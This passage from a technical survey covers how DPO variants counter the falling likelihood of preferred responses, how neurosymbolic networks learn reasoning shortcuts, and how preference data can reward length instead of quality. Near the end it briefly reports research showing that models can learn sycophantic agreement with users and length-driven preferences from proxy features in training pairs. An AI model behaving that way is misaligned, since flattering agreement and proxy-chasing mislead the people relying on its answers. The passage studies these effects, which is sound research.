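The cross-entropy term pushes the preferred response up with constant strength λ. DPO's push is at most β and fades as the margin grows, so a small λ can be enough to keep the preferred response likely. In the earlier example, the gradients of the two log-probabilities have lengths 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1.2. With β at 0.1, DPO starts with a push of 0.05 on each response. The table gives the resulting changes per unit of step size.

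| λ | Preferred log-probability | Dispreferred log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| 0.1 | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| 0.3 | +0.29 | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| 1 | +0.99 | +1.06 | −0.07 |

Setting λ to 0.01 stops the preferred response from becoming less likely, with almost no downside. At 0.3, the dispreferred response also becomes more likely because it shares so much with the preferred one, and at 1 the margin between them shrinks. The right λ depends on how much the two responses overlap, which varies from pair to pair.

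In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the term reversed the fall. But it trains the model to produce the preferred response even when that response is bad, like the better of the two brake-fluid answers.

### DPOP

DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, asks for less, because its penalty applies only while the preferred response is below its reference probability. The loss is

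−log σ( β [ m − α max(0, log(r_w / w)) ] )

where α is a whole number, between 5 and 500 in the original work. Suppose that training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the dispreferred one to a quarter. The margin is then log 2, or about 0.69, and DPO treats this as progress. With α at 1, the DPOP penalty is also log 2, so the loss is back where it started. With α at 5 and β at 1, the loss rises from 0.69 to 2.83.

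To translate DPOP into logic, Richardson and colleagues set α to 1 and drop the maximum. The fraction becomes w² r_l / (l r_w²), and each squared term is represented by two copies of its statement. Under the core formula, if the reference model accepts y_w in both copies and the trained model accepts y_l, then the trained model accepts y_w in both copies and the reference model accepts y_l.

Compared with DPO, the model loses credit in truth-table rows where one copy of "y_w is valid" is true and the other is false. These rows make up a share 1 − w of the weight that DPO counts in the model's favour, which is 70 percent when w is 0.3 and 97 percent when w is 0.03. No row newly counts against the model, and rows where the trained model accepts neither response are still left out, as in DPO. The penalty when the preferred response's probability falls therefore comes entirely from repeating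 the statement "y_w is valid".

The maximum is harder to express in logic. Richardson and colleagues suggest setting the copies' probability to 1 whenever the preferred response is above its reference level, which turns the loss back into DPO. This gives the right numbers, but it puts the switch in the weights rather than the formula.

When the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, DPOP's gradient puts 1 + α times as much weight on raising its log-probability as on lowering that of the dispreferred response. With α at 5, the preferred response can keep falling only if the inner product of the two log-probability gradients is more than six times the squared length of the preferred response's gradient.

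### A different penalty for leaving the reference model

The penalty in DPO's derivation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, one of the f-divergences, which add up f(t) over all responses, weighted by their reference probabilities. Here t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence uses f(t) = t log t. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ask which other functions could take its place. The loss becomes

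−log σ( β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l) )

Later work shows that, for smooth enough f, the derivation works exactly when f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero. The function doesn't have to be convex, although earlier work had required it to be.

To prevent displacement, Pipano and colleagues also require f to have its minimum at t = 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The function t log t doesn't meet it, because its minimum is at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The penalty on a single response is therefore smallest when the response has 0.37 times its reference probability. Normally this doesn't matter much, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. But minimizing the same loss also solves a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, as Asadi and colleagues found for DPO. There, every response in the dataset ends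 up with at most 0.37 times its reference probability, provided some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

Their choice is f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives a loss called SquaredPO:

−log σ( β [ (log t_w)/t_w − (log t_l)/t_l ] )

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TL;DR summaries for up to four epochs, and GPT-4 compared the fine-tuned model's summaries with those of the original model. χPO is an earlier loss from the same family.

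| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

Preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.6 percent kept becoming less likely in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO. After one epoch, the two methods scored almost the same on general benchmarks. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.2 percent for SquaredPO and 29.6 percent for DPO.

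SquaredPO doesn't penalize the probabilities of both responses falling together, though. If t_w is 0.5 and t_l is 0.25, cutting both to a tenth of their values leaves the DPO loss unchanged but lowers the SquaredPO loss from 0.67 to 0.35 (with β at 0.01, the value used in the experiment). SquaredPO's stability more likely comes from its loss getting close to its minimum much sooner. With the preferred response at its reference level, lowering the log-probability of the dispreferred one by 4 brings the SquaredPO loss down to 0.11. DPO would need a margin of 218 to reach the same loss.

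This early stop also limits what the model learns. The score (log t)/t peaks at t = e, so the loss starts pushing the preferred response's probability back down once it reaches 2.7 times the reference value. That is a tiny change for a whole summary. A win rate of 51 percent after four epochs is about what a model that had barely changed would get. The low β, which holds DPO only loosely to the reference model, may also explain part of DPO's decline. Pipano and colleagues chose β to suit DPO and did not tune it for SquaredPO.

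SquaredPO changes which model is optimal, but it has no preference structure because its scores are not logarithms of weighted model counts. The logical account therefore covers only some of the fixes that change which model is optimal.

### Weakening the push against the dispreferred response

Another group of repairs multiplies the dispreferred term by a coefficient k:

−log σ( β [ log t_w − k log t_l ] )

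The coefficient k may depend on the current model, but training treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. A small gradient step changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − k⟨g_w, g_l⟩ and that of the dispreferred response in proportion to ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − k‖g_l‖². With the gradients from the earlier example, the preferred response becomes more likely when k is below 0.83, and the dispreferred response does too when k is below 0.3.

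In logical terms, k is only an exponent, like β, and doesn't move any row of the truth table. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because a constant k below 1 does increase the loss when the probabilities of both responses fall together.

**Gating.** Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reduce k when the dispreferred response is already unlikely, since that is when the squeezing effect is strongest. Their gate is

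k = σ( a (s − τ) )

where s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the dispreferred response, a is 50 and the threshold τ is 0.10. An alternative version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.005. That version can never reduce k below 0.44.

The gate changes the balance between the push on the preferred response and the push against the dispreferred one, and it also keeps the pair from dropping out of training. Suppose the preferred response is at its reference log-probability and the dispreferred one has fallen 40 below its own. With β at 0.1, DPO weights this pair by σ(−4), or 0.018. With the gate at k = 0.1, the weight is σ(−0.4), or 0.40. The push on the preferred response is then 22 times as strong as under DPO, and even the push against the dispreferred one is about twice as strong.

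Mouiche and Bahi tested four models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters on two datasets. The preferred response's log-probability rose with gating in all eight combinations of model and dataset. DPO lowered it by 11.9 for the smallest model, Pythia-410M, on the Anthropic-HH dataset, but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, so gating had little decline to correct in that model. Gating added less than 5 percent to training time.

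**Asymmetric constraints.** Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, work with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They worry that when a correct description loses probability, the model will fall back on what usually appears in text and describe things that are not in the image. Writing R_w and R_l for β log t_w and β log t_l, they set

k = (R_w − T) / R_l, where T = 0.1 × (total number of tokens in the two responses)

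and clip the result, in practice to between 0.3 and 0.95. If R_w is 20, R_l is −20 and T is 30, k is 0.5. The idea is to relax the push against the dispreferred response once the pair has reached its target.

For a long pair, k drops only once the scaled margin reaches 30, and by then the pair's weight in the gradient is about 10^−13. The coefficient k can matter earlier for answers of a few tokens. It can also matter for pairs that lag behind the rest of their batch, because Huang and colleagues compute k per batch.

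They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 proprietary pairs and compared ACPO with DPO, IPO, SimPO and two DPO variants. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before this training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. The corresponding scores on an instruction-following test were 0.480, 0.500 and 0.570.

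ACPO did not reduce the margin. R_w ended near +10 and R_l near −20, compared with +2 and −25 for DPO. DPO's final R_w was still above its starting value of zero, so on average the preferred responses were more probable after DPO than before it. Their probability had fallen from an earlier peak, but this is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

**Token weights.** A dispreferred response usually contains much that is correct, and DPO penalizes all of it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each of its tokens a separate weight:

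k_t = σ( −s_t / max |s| )

Here s_t measures how well the token's gradient aligns with the gradient of the preferred response or with the average gradient of all preferred responses, whichever alignment is larger. The maximum runs over the tokens in the response, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Tokens that support the preferred response get lower weights.

Starting from the supervised version of Olmo 3 7B, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 41.34 for the best other method. However, GAW-PO and DPO differed in learning rate as well as loss, with GAW-PO's rate five times as high. A second comparison used the same learning rate for both and varied β. DPO did best at a β of 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO scored 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any β tested.

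Dutulescu and colleagues also ran two controls at a β of 0.002. Giving every token the same weight of 0.489 produced an average score of 45.73, and random weights produced 44.46. So most of the recovery came from roughly halving the penalty on the dispreferred response, and choosing the right tokens added about 2 points. Choosing tokens helped most on HumanEval+, a programming test, where the computed weights scored 75.35 and the uniform ones 62.40. These scores are for finished models, so they show that the weights prevent a collapse, but they don't measure how the preferred responses' probabilities changed. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although the same weights can be reused for many runs.

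### Changing the data

Filtering leaves the loss unchanged and removes the pairs whose two responses the model represents most similarly. In the refusal experiment, it reversed the drop in refusals, but the preferred responses still became less likely. The model also loses whatever it could have learned from the removed pairs, which were 95 percent of the total in that experiment, whereas token weighting keeps every pair.

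Another option, from Ren and Sutherland, is to extend the supervised stage before DPO. This did not help by itself in Mouiche and Bahi's tests, where the preferred response's log-probability fell by 12.2 with the extension and by 11.9 without it.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

Two studies come close to a fair comparison between changing what the loss rewards and changing only step sizes or data. In one, the refusal experiment, filtering did better than the cross-entropy term on the same models and prompts, though it left far fewer pairs to train on.

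Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M on the same 5,001 pairs with several methods. One, Cal-DPO, adds squared terms that pull log t_w towards +5 and log t_l towards −5, which changes the goal of training. Another, DPO-Shift, multiplies the dispreferred term by a coefficient that is the same for every pair. The table gives changes in log-probability from the start of DPO.

| Method | What it changes | Margin | Preferred response | Unrelated text |
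|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Longer supervised stage, then DPO | starting model | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | loss | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | loss | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO-Shift | step size | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| Gated DPO | step size | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated Cal-DPO | both | +7.15 | +1.51 | −1.04 |

Cal-DPO and gating raised the likelihood of the preferred response by about the same amount. Their margins were more than 40 percent smaller than DPO's, mostly because the likelihood of the dispreferred response fell much less. Both also did far less damage to unrelated text, so the smaller margin may be worth accepting. IPO nearly stopped the fall in the preferred response's likelihood, which the logical account could not have predicted because IPO has the same truth table as DPO.

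Small differences in this table mean little. In a separate set of runs that Mouiche and Bahi call directly comparable, the preferred response changed by −4.84 under DPO and by +3.50 under gating, a much larger discrepancy than the gap between gating and Cal-DPO.

The table also doesn't show which method produces the best answers. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judge gated models only against their ungated versions, on 30 prompts, and report win rates between 52.0 and 68.7 percent. Each comparison ran twice, giving 60 verdicts, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 60. The most direct comparison of methods also omits DPOP and the cross-entropy term, the repairs with the clearest logical reading.

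## Satisfying a constraint or a preference for the wrong reason

Even when a loss keeps preferred responses likely, it does not determine what the model learns from them. If the better answers in a dataset are also the longer ones, a model can rank every pair correctly by favouring length. Researchers who combine neural networks with logic have studied a closely related failure, called a reasoning shortcut, in tasks where they can check exactly what the network has learned.

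### Right sums from wrong digits

These systems work in two stages. A neural network takes an input, such as two images, and predicts concepts, such as the digit in each image. Fixed rules then turn the concepts into a label, such as the sum of the digits. The training data contain the labels but not the concepts.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always gives the right instruction. If developers reuse that network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians.

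The paper's smallest arithmetic example has only three sums. Suppose the network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4.

| Images | Correct reading | Shortcut reading | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 | 0 + 4 | 4 |

The network gets every sum right despite misidentifying every digit. More training on these sums would not help, because the loss is already at its minimum. The mistake shows up only on a new combination such as 0 and 3, which the network would add up to 5.

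Vacuous satisfaction is a different failure. Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested for both failures in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. In one task, they removed every label for the digit 6 and supplied the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6". A network trained with semantic loss never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it always satisfied the rule vacuously, but it recognized none of the 6s. Two of the other methods avoided this and recognized more than 90 percent of them.

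In another task, Takemura and Inoue used the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. All the sums stay correct if a network reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or if it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Their own method and NeurASP, an established system, both classified 41.1 percent of the digits correctly. That is almost exactly the share of zeros and ones in the test images, so the networks probably learned those two digits and misread the other three, as they would with either shortcut.

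Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 rules out both shortcuts. With it, NeurASP scored 97.4 percent and Takemura and Inoue's method 68.3 percent. Semantic loss stayed at 19.1 percent, about what a network would score by giving the same answer every time. Since the rules now allowed only one reading, this low score came from a failure of training, not a reasoning shortcut.

### Counting the shortcuts

A shortcut can exist whenever the rules give the same label to more than one combination of concepts. To count shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues assume that each input determines its true concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Let g be a true combination, α(g) the combination the network reports for it, and β the rules that compute the label. The network fits the data perfectly if

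β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of maps α that meet this condition equals the number of perfect solutions in which the network is certain of its concepts. One of them is the correct reading and the rest are shortcuts.

For example, suppose the concepts are three bits and the label records whether the number of ones is odd. Each label fits four of the eight combinations. If the network can report any combination for any other, it can report any of the four with the same label for each true combination and still get the label right. This allows 4^4 = 256 mappings per label and 256^2 = 65,536 in total, even when the training data include all eight combinations. Several changes to training reduce this number.

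| Training | Perfect solutions |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 4^4 × 4^4 = 65,536 |
| Concepts also given for one combination per label | 4^3 × 4^3 = 4,096 |
| Network must also be able to reconstruct the input | 4! × 4! = 576 |
| Same network reads each bit separately | 1 |

Reconstruction helps because the network can no longer read two different inputs the same way. Reading the bits separately helps more, since the network then has only one reading for 0 and one for 1. It could still read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, but with three bits this turns an odd number of ones into an even number, so the labels would be wrong. With two bits, every label would still be correct.

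### What the remedies achieved

Marconato and colleagues compared three methods. DeepProbLog computes the probability of the label by exact weighted model counting, semantic loss adds a penalty based on the same count, and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) use product fuzzy logic. With each method, they trained models until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the three-bit task, all the models had learned a shortcut. On sums of two digits, with all 100 combinations in the training data, 96.7 percent of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9 percent of the semantic loss models and all the LTN models had learned one. When the network read each bit or digit separately, no model learned a shortcut.

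Reading each digit separately does not ensure correct readings when some combinations are missing from training. In a harder task, the training sums paired even digits only with even digits and odd only with odd. Reading 0, 2 and 4 as one higher and 6 and 8 as one lower leaves every training sum of even digits unchanged. Solving the equations gives six possible readings for the even digits and six for the odd ones, or 36 in total, although Marconato and colleagues give 49. Labelling the digits 4 and 9 directly should determine the others.

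The table gives the F1 score for the digits. The entropy term encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

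The labels for 4 and 9 leave only one perfect solution, but they did little by themselves. The number of solutions does not determine which one gradient descent will approach, or whether it will reach any. Some of the failed models used only three of the ten digits, which the entropy term discourages.

The most reliable remedy was to train on two tasks at once. For the three sums in the first example, Marconato and colleagues also trained the network to predict the products. The product labels force the network to read 0 as 0, and the sums then determine the other digits. Across the three methods, the F1 score for the digits was 0.0 with sums alone, between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone, and at least 98.3 with both.

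Products alone don't determine how the network reads 2, because 2 appears only in 0 × 2, which is zero whatever digit the network reads in its place. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found the same weakness in a larger set of arithmetic tasks. Ten models made 94 errors in which the label was right but the digits were wrong, and in all 94 the product was zero. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero had, every such error involved 7 instead. Random misreadings would also have clustered in these cases, but at a rate of 6.2 per model instead of the observed 9.4. The rule therefore explains where the errors occur, and training makes them more frequent.

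Concept labels can also lower a model's score on the task itself. On a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the car's actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

### Exact counting does not remove shortcuts

DeepProbLog and semantic loss both use exact weighted model counting, yet they learned shortcuts about as often as LTN did. Marconato and colleagues prove that the three methods share every shortcut in which the network is certain of its concepts. When the network is certain, every statement has the value 0 or 1, and at those values all these logics agree with the truth table. A wrong reading that satisfies the rules therefore has the lowest possible loss under any of them. Exact counting removes errors in evaluating a formula but doesn't make the formula less ambiguous.

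At intermediate values, exact counting can even accept more solutions than fuzzy logic does. Take the rule "a or c", and a model that gives probability one half to "only a" and one half to "only c". The rule holds in both cases, so its weighted model count is 1. Product fuzzy logic uses only the degrees of a and c, which are both 0.5, and gives 0.75. Marconato and colleagues prove that under weighted model counting any mixture of perfect solutions is also perfect, so if there are two, there are infinitely many. But most neurosymbolic systems can't represent such mixtures, because they predict each concept independently.

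### How independence produces overconfidence

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, explain what this restriction does to training. Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. If a network gives the two lights independent probabilities r and g, the semantic loss of this rule is −log(1 − rg). It reaches zero only if r or g is zero.

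Suppose the network favors neither light, with r and g both at 0.5. It then gives probability 0.25 to the forbidden case, and the loss is 0.29. Training pushes the probability that one particular light is on toward zero, although neither the rule nor the image supports that choice. A model that could put half its probability on "only red" and half on "only green" would have zero loss without favoring either light.

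van Krieken and colleagues generalize this with the notion of an implicant, a set of truth values for some of the statements that guarantees the formula whatever the others are. An independent model minimizes the semantic loss exactly when the statements it is certain about form an implicant. The preference rule l → w has two simple implicants, "not l" and "w". Its semantic loss can therefore reach zero only if the model is certain that the dispreferred response is invalid or that the preferred one is valid. Being torn between "both are valid" and "neither is valid" is consistent with the rule, but an independent model with w and l at 0.5 again has a loss of 0.29.

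They also prove that the perfect solutions are often isolated from one another. If the rule requires exactly one of two statements to be true, an independent model has two perfect solutions, and every path between them passes through higher loss. A model that has converged to the wrong one is therefore unlikely to leave it.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, object that this bias comes from training only on examples that obey the rule. They represented traffic lights with images of digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and included examples labelled as violations. Independent models trained on this data did not show the bias.

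Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, pointing out that this traffic-light task has no reasoning shortcut. Only a pair of ones is a violation, so the network can learn what a 1 looks like from the violations, and then what a 0 looks like from the other examples. They instead used a task with a shortcut, where the label records whether two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, show different digits. All 20 independent models learned the labels, but 11 swapped 0 and 1.

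They also trained joint models, which give a probability to each combination of digits. The "even spread" loss in the table rewards a model for dividing its probability equally among all combinations that fit the label. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model and loss | Label accuracy | Digit accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
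| Joint, semantic loss | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, even spread | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 |

The joint model with the even-spread loss identified the digits no better than the others, and no model could do so reliably from these labels. But it was appropriately unsure, so anyone who wanted to reuse its concepts could see that they were unreliable. Being able to represent uncertainty was not enough, since the joint model trained with semantic loss was still badly overconfident. On the traffic-light task, where the labels determine the digits, the even-spread model got only 75.7 percent of them right, compared with 99.9 percent for the independent model.

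Later work has tried both approaches. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) drops the independence assumption so that a model can represent its uncertainty between readings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) supplies the missing information, using one labelled image per digit to decide between readings that the labels leave open.

### Length in preference data

A preference label records that one response is better but not why. The preferred response may be more accurate, or it may be longer, better formatted or more agreeable to the user. Length is the easiest of these to measure and has received the most attention.

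Work on length in DPO goes back to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024). According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the reward implied by a DPO model, β log(π/π_ref), correlates only weakly with length on preference data similar to its training data, but substantially on responses the trained model writes itself. Checking the model on held-out pairs from the same dataset would therefore miss much of the correlation with length.

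Their correction, R-DPO, adds a multiple of the difference in length, |y_w| − |y_l|, to the scaled margin. This lowers the starting loss on pairs whose preferred response is longer, so those pairs count for less in training and pairs whose preferred response is shorter count for more. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the likelihood is computed, and reports better performance with outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter.

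*BA-DPO* (2026) compares several corrections on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from real annotators, using models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. R-DPO removed 77 to 89 percent of the extra length that DPO had added. But it also reversed the bias, so the model now favoured the shorter response in pairs that differed in length. Group-DRO, which is meant for groups of annotators who disagree, changed neither the length nor the bias, because the annotators shared a preference for longer answers.

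BA-DPO learns the strength of the bias, which settled between 0.69 and 0.81. Counting every win by a longer response as bias would give 0.99. The lower value is plausible because longer answers are sometimes better. It is harder to tell whether the correction improves the answers. At 8 billion parameters, the judge gave DPO 6.5 and BA-DPO 6.1, but it ranked all the methods from longest answers to shortest, so BA-DPO's lower score may only reflect its shorter answers.

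Developers train reward models on the same kind of pairs, but these models aren't all biased in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether they prefer correct solutions to school maths problems over incorrect ones. The last column shows their accuracy on verbose solutions after an intervention inside the model to cancel the length bias.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose | Verbose, after correction |
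|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa did much better when the correct solution was verbose, and the two larger models did better when it was concise. After the correction, DeBERTa was no better than guessing on verbose solutions, so most of its apparent success there had depended on the signal the correction removed. A single length penalty would help some of these models and make others worse.

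Preference pairs can also use the writer's identity as a proxy for quality, as the Olmo 3 pairs do by preferring a large model's answers to a much smaller one's. A model could satisfy these pairs by learning anything that reliably distinguishes the larger model's writing, including its tone, formatting or readiness to agree with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, which describes these pairs, argues that a model can learn to agree with the user from pairs that are not about agreement.

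### How far the analogy goes

A preference pair can fail to show why one response was preferred, as a small calculation illustrates. Suppose a model's scaled margin is the sum of two parts, one for being correct and one for being long. In every training pair, the preferred response is both correct and long, and the other is neither. The table compares three models using the logistic loss.

| Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Loss if the correct answer is longer | Loss if the correct answer is shorter |
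|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

All the training pairs are of the kind in the third column, so the three models have the same loss. Their losses would differ only on a pair with a short correct answer and a long incorrect one.

Changing the logic also cannot distinguish two models that give the training responses the same probabilities for different reasons. The formulas behind preference losses contain statements such as "y_w is valid" and "y_l is valid", but none about whether a response is correct or long. Every loss built from those formulas, by weighted model counting or by fuzzy logic, depends only on the probabilities of the whole responses, so it has the same value for both models. The choice of loss can still affect which of these models training reaches. For example, SimPO's length normalization made a large difference to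 output length by changing how w and l are computed, while the formula stayed the same.

The analogy is looser in other respects. We can compare the concepts a digit classifier outputs with the images, but a language model trained on preferences has no separate output for "correct", so we can only infer why it favors a response from how it behaves on other pairs. Each image also has one correct reading, whereas length may be part of what people value.

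Another difference is that a reasoning shortcut fits the training labels perfectly, while preferring the longer response usually fits most pairs but not all. A model that also learned about quality could therefore reach a lower loss. Length bias in real data is often closer to an ordinary spurious correlation, which Marconato and colleagues distinguish from a reasoning shortcut. The strict analogy applies when the surface feature and the intended reason favor the same response in every pair.

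None of this involves vacuous satisfaction. A model that relies on length can make the preferred response very likely and the dispreferred one very unlikely, which is the row of the truth table that every preference loss rewards. Leaving the both-false row out of the count therefore doesn't reduce the reliance on length. Adding a cross-entropy term may even increase it, because the term trains the model directly on preferred responses, which tend to be long. Tracking the two log-probabilities, which reveals vacuous satisfaction, would not reveal this problem.

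### Richer labels and more varied pairs

The experiments with digits suggest that labelling the reasons for a preference would help most. Annotators could judge correctness, tone and completeness separately, much as Marconato and colleagues supplied labels for individual concepts or for a second task. Separate judgements cost more than a single choice between two responses, and annotators may still let length influence their judgement of correctness.

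Adding statements about qualities to the formula is not enough without such labels. Suppose the rule is that a response is valid if it is correct, and the model has two new outputs called "correct" and "long". If the two qualities always occur together in the data, the model can use the "correct" output for length and the "long" output for correctness and still fit every pair. That would be a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, and exact weighted model counting would not detect it.

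Length is a special case because a program can label it automatically. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a reward model with two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other trained not to. The second output's correlation with length fell almost to zero, and the model's accuracy on preferences stayed largely the same. But removing the correlation also removes any real connection between length and quality. The paper's main argument is that correcting a single bias shifts training pressure toward other biases.

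More varied pairs can help without any new kind of label, but a few pairs in which the correct answer is shorter are not enough. In the calculation above, suppose that the correct answer is shorter in 10 of every 100 pairs and that the weight on correctness is 2. The weight on length that minimizes the average loss is still about 1.3. It falls to zero only when the correct answer is shorter as often as it is longer. Developers could balance the data for length, but they would have to do the same for every other feature that might stand in for quality, including those that nobody has thought to measure.
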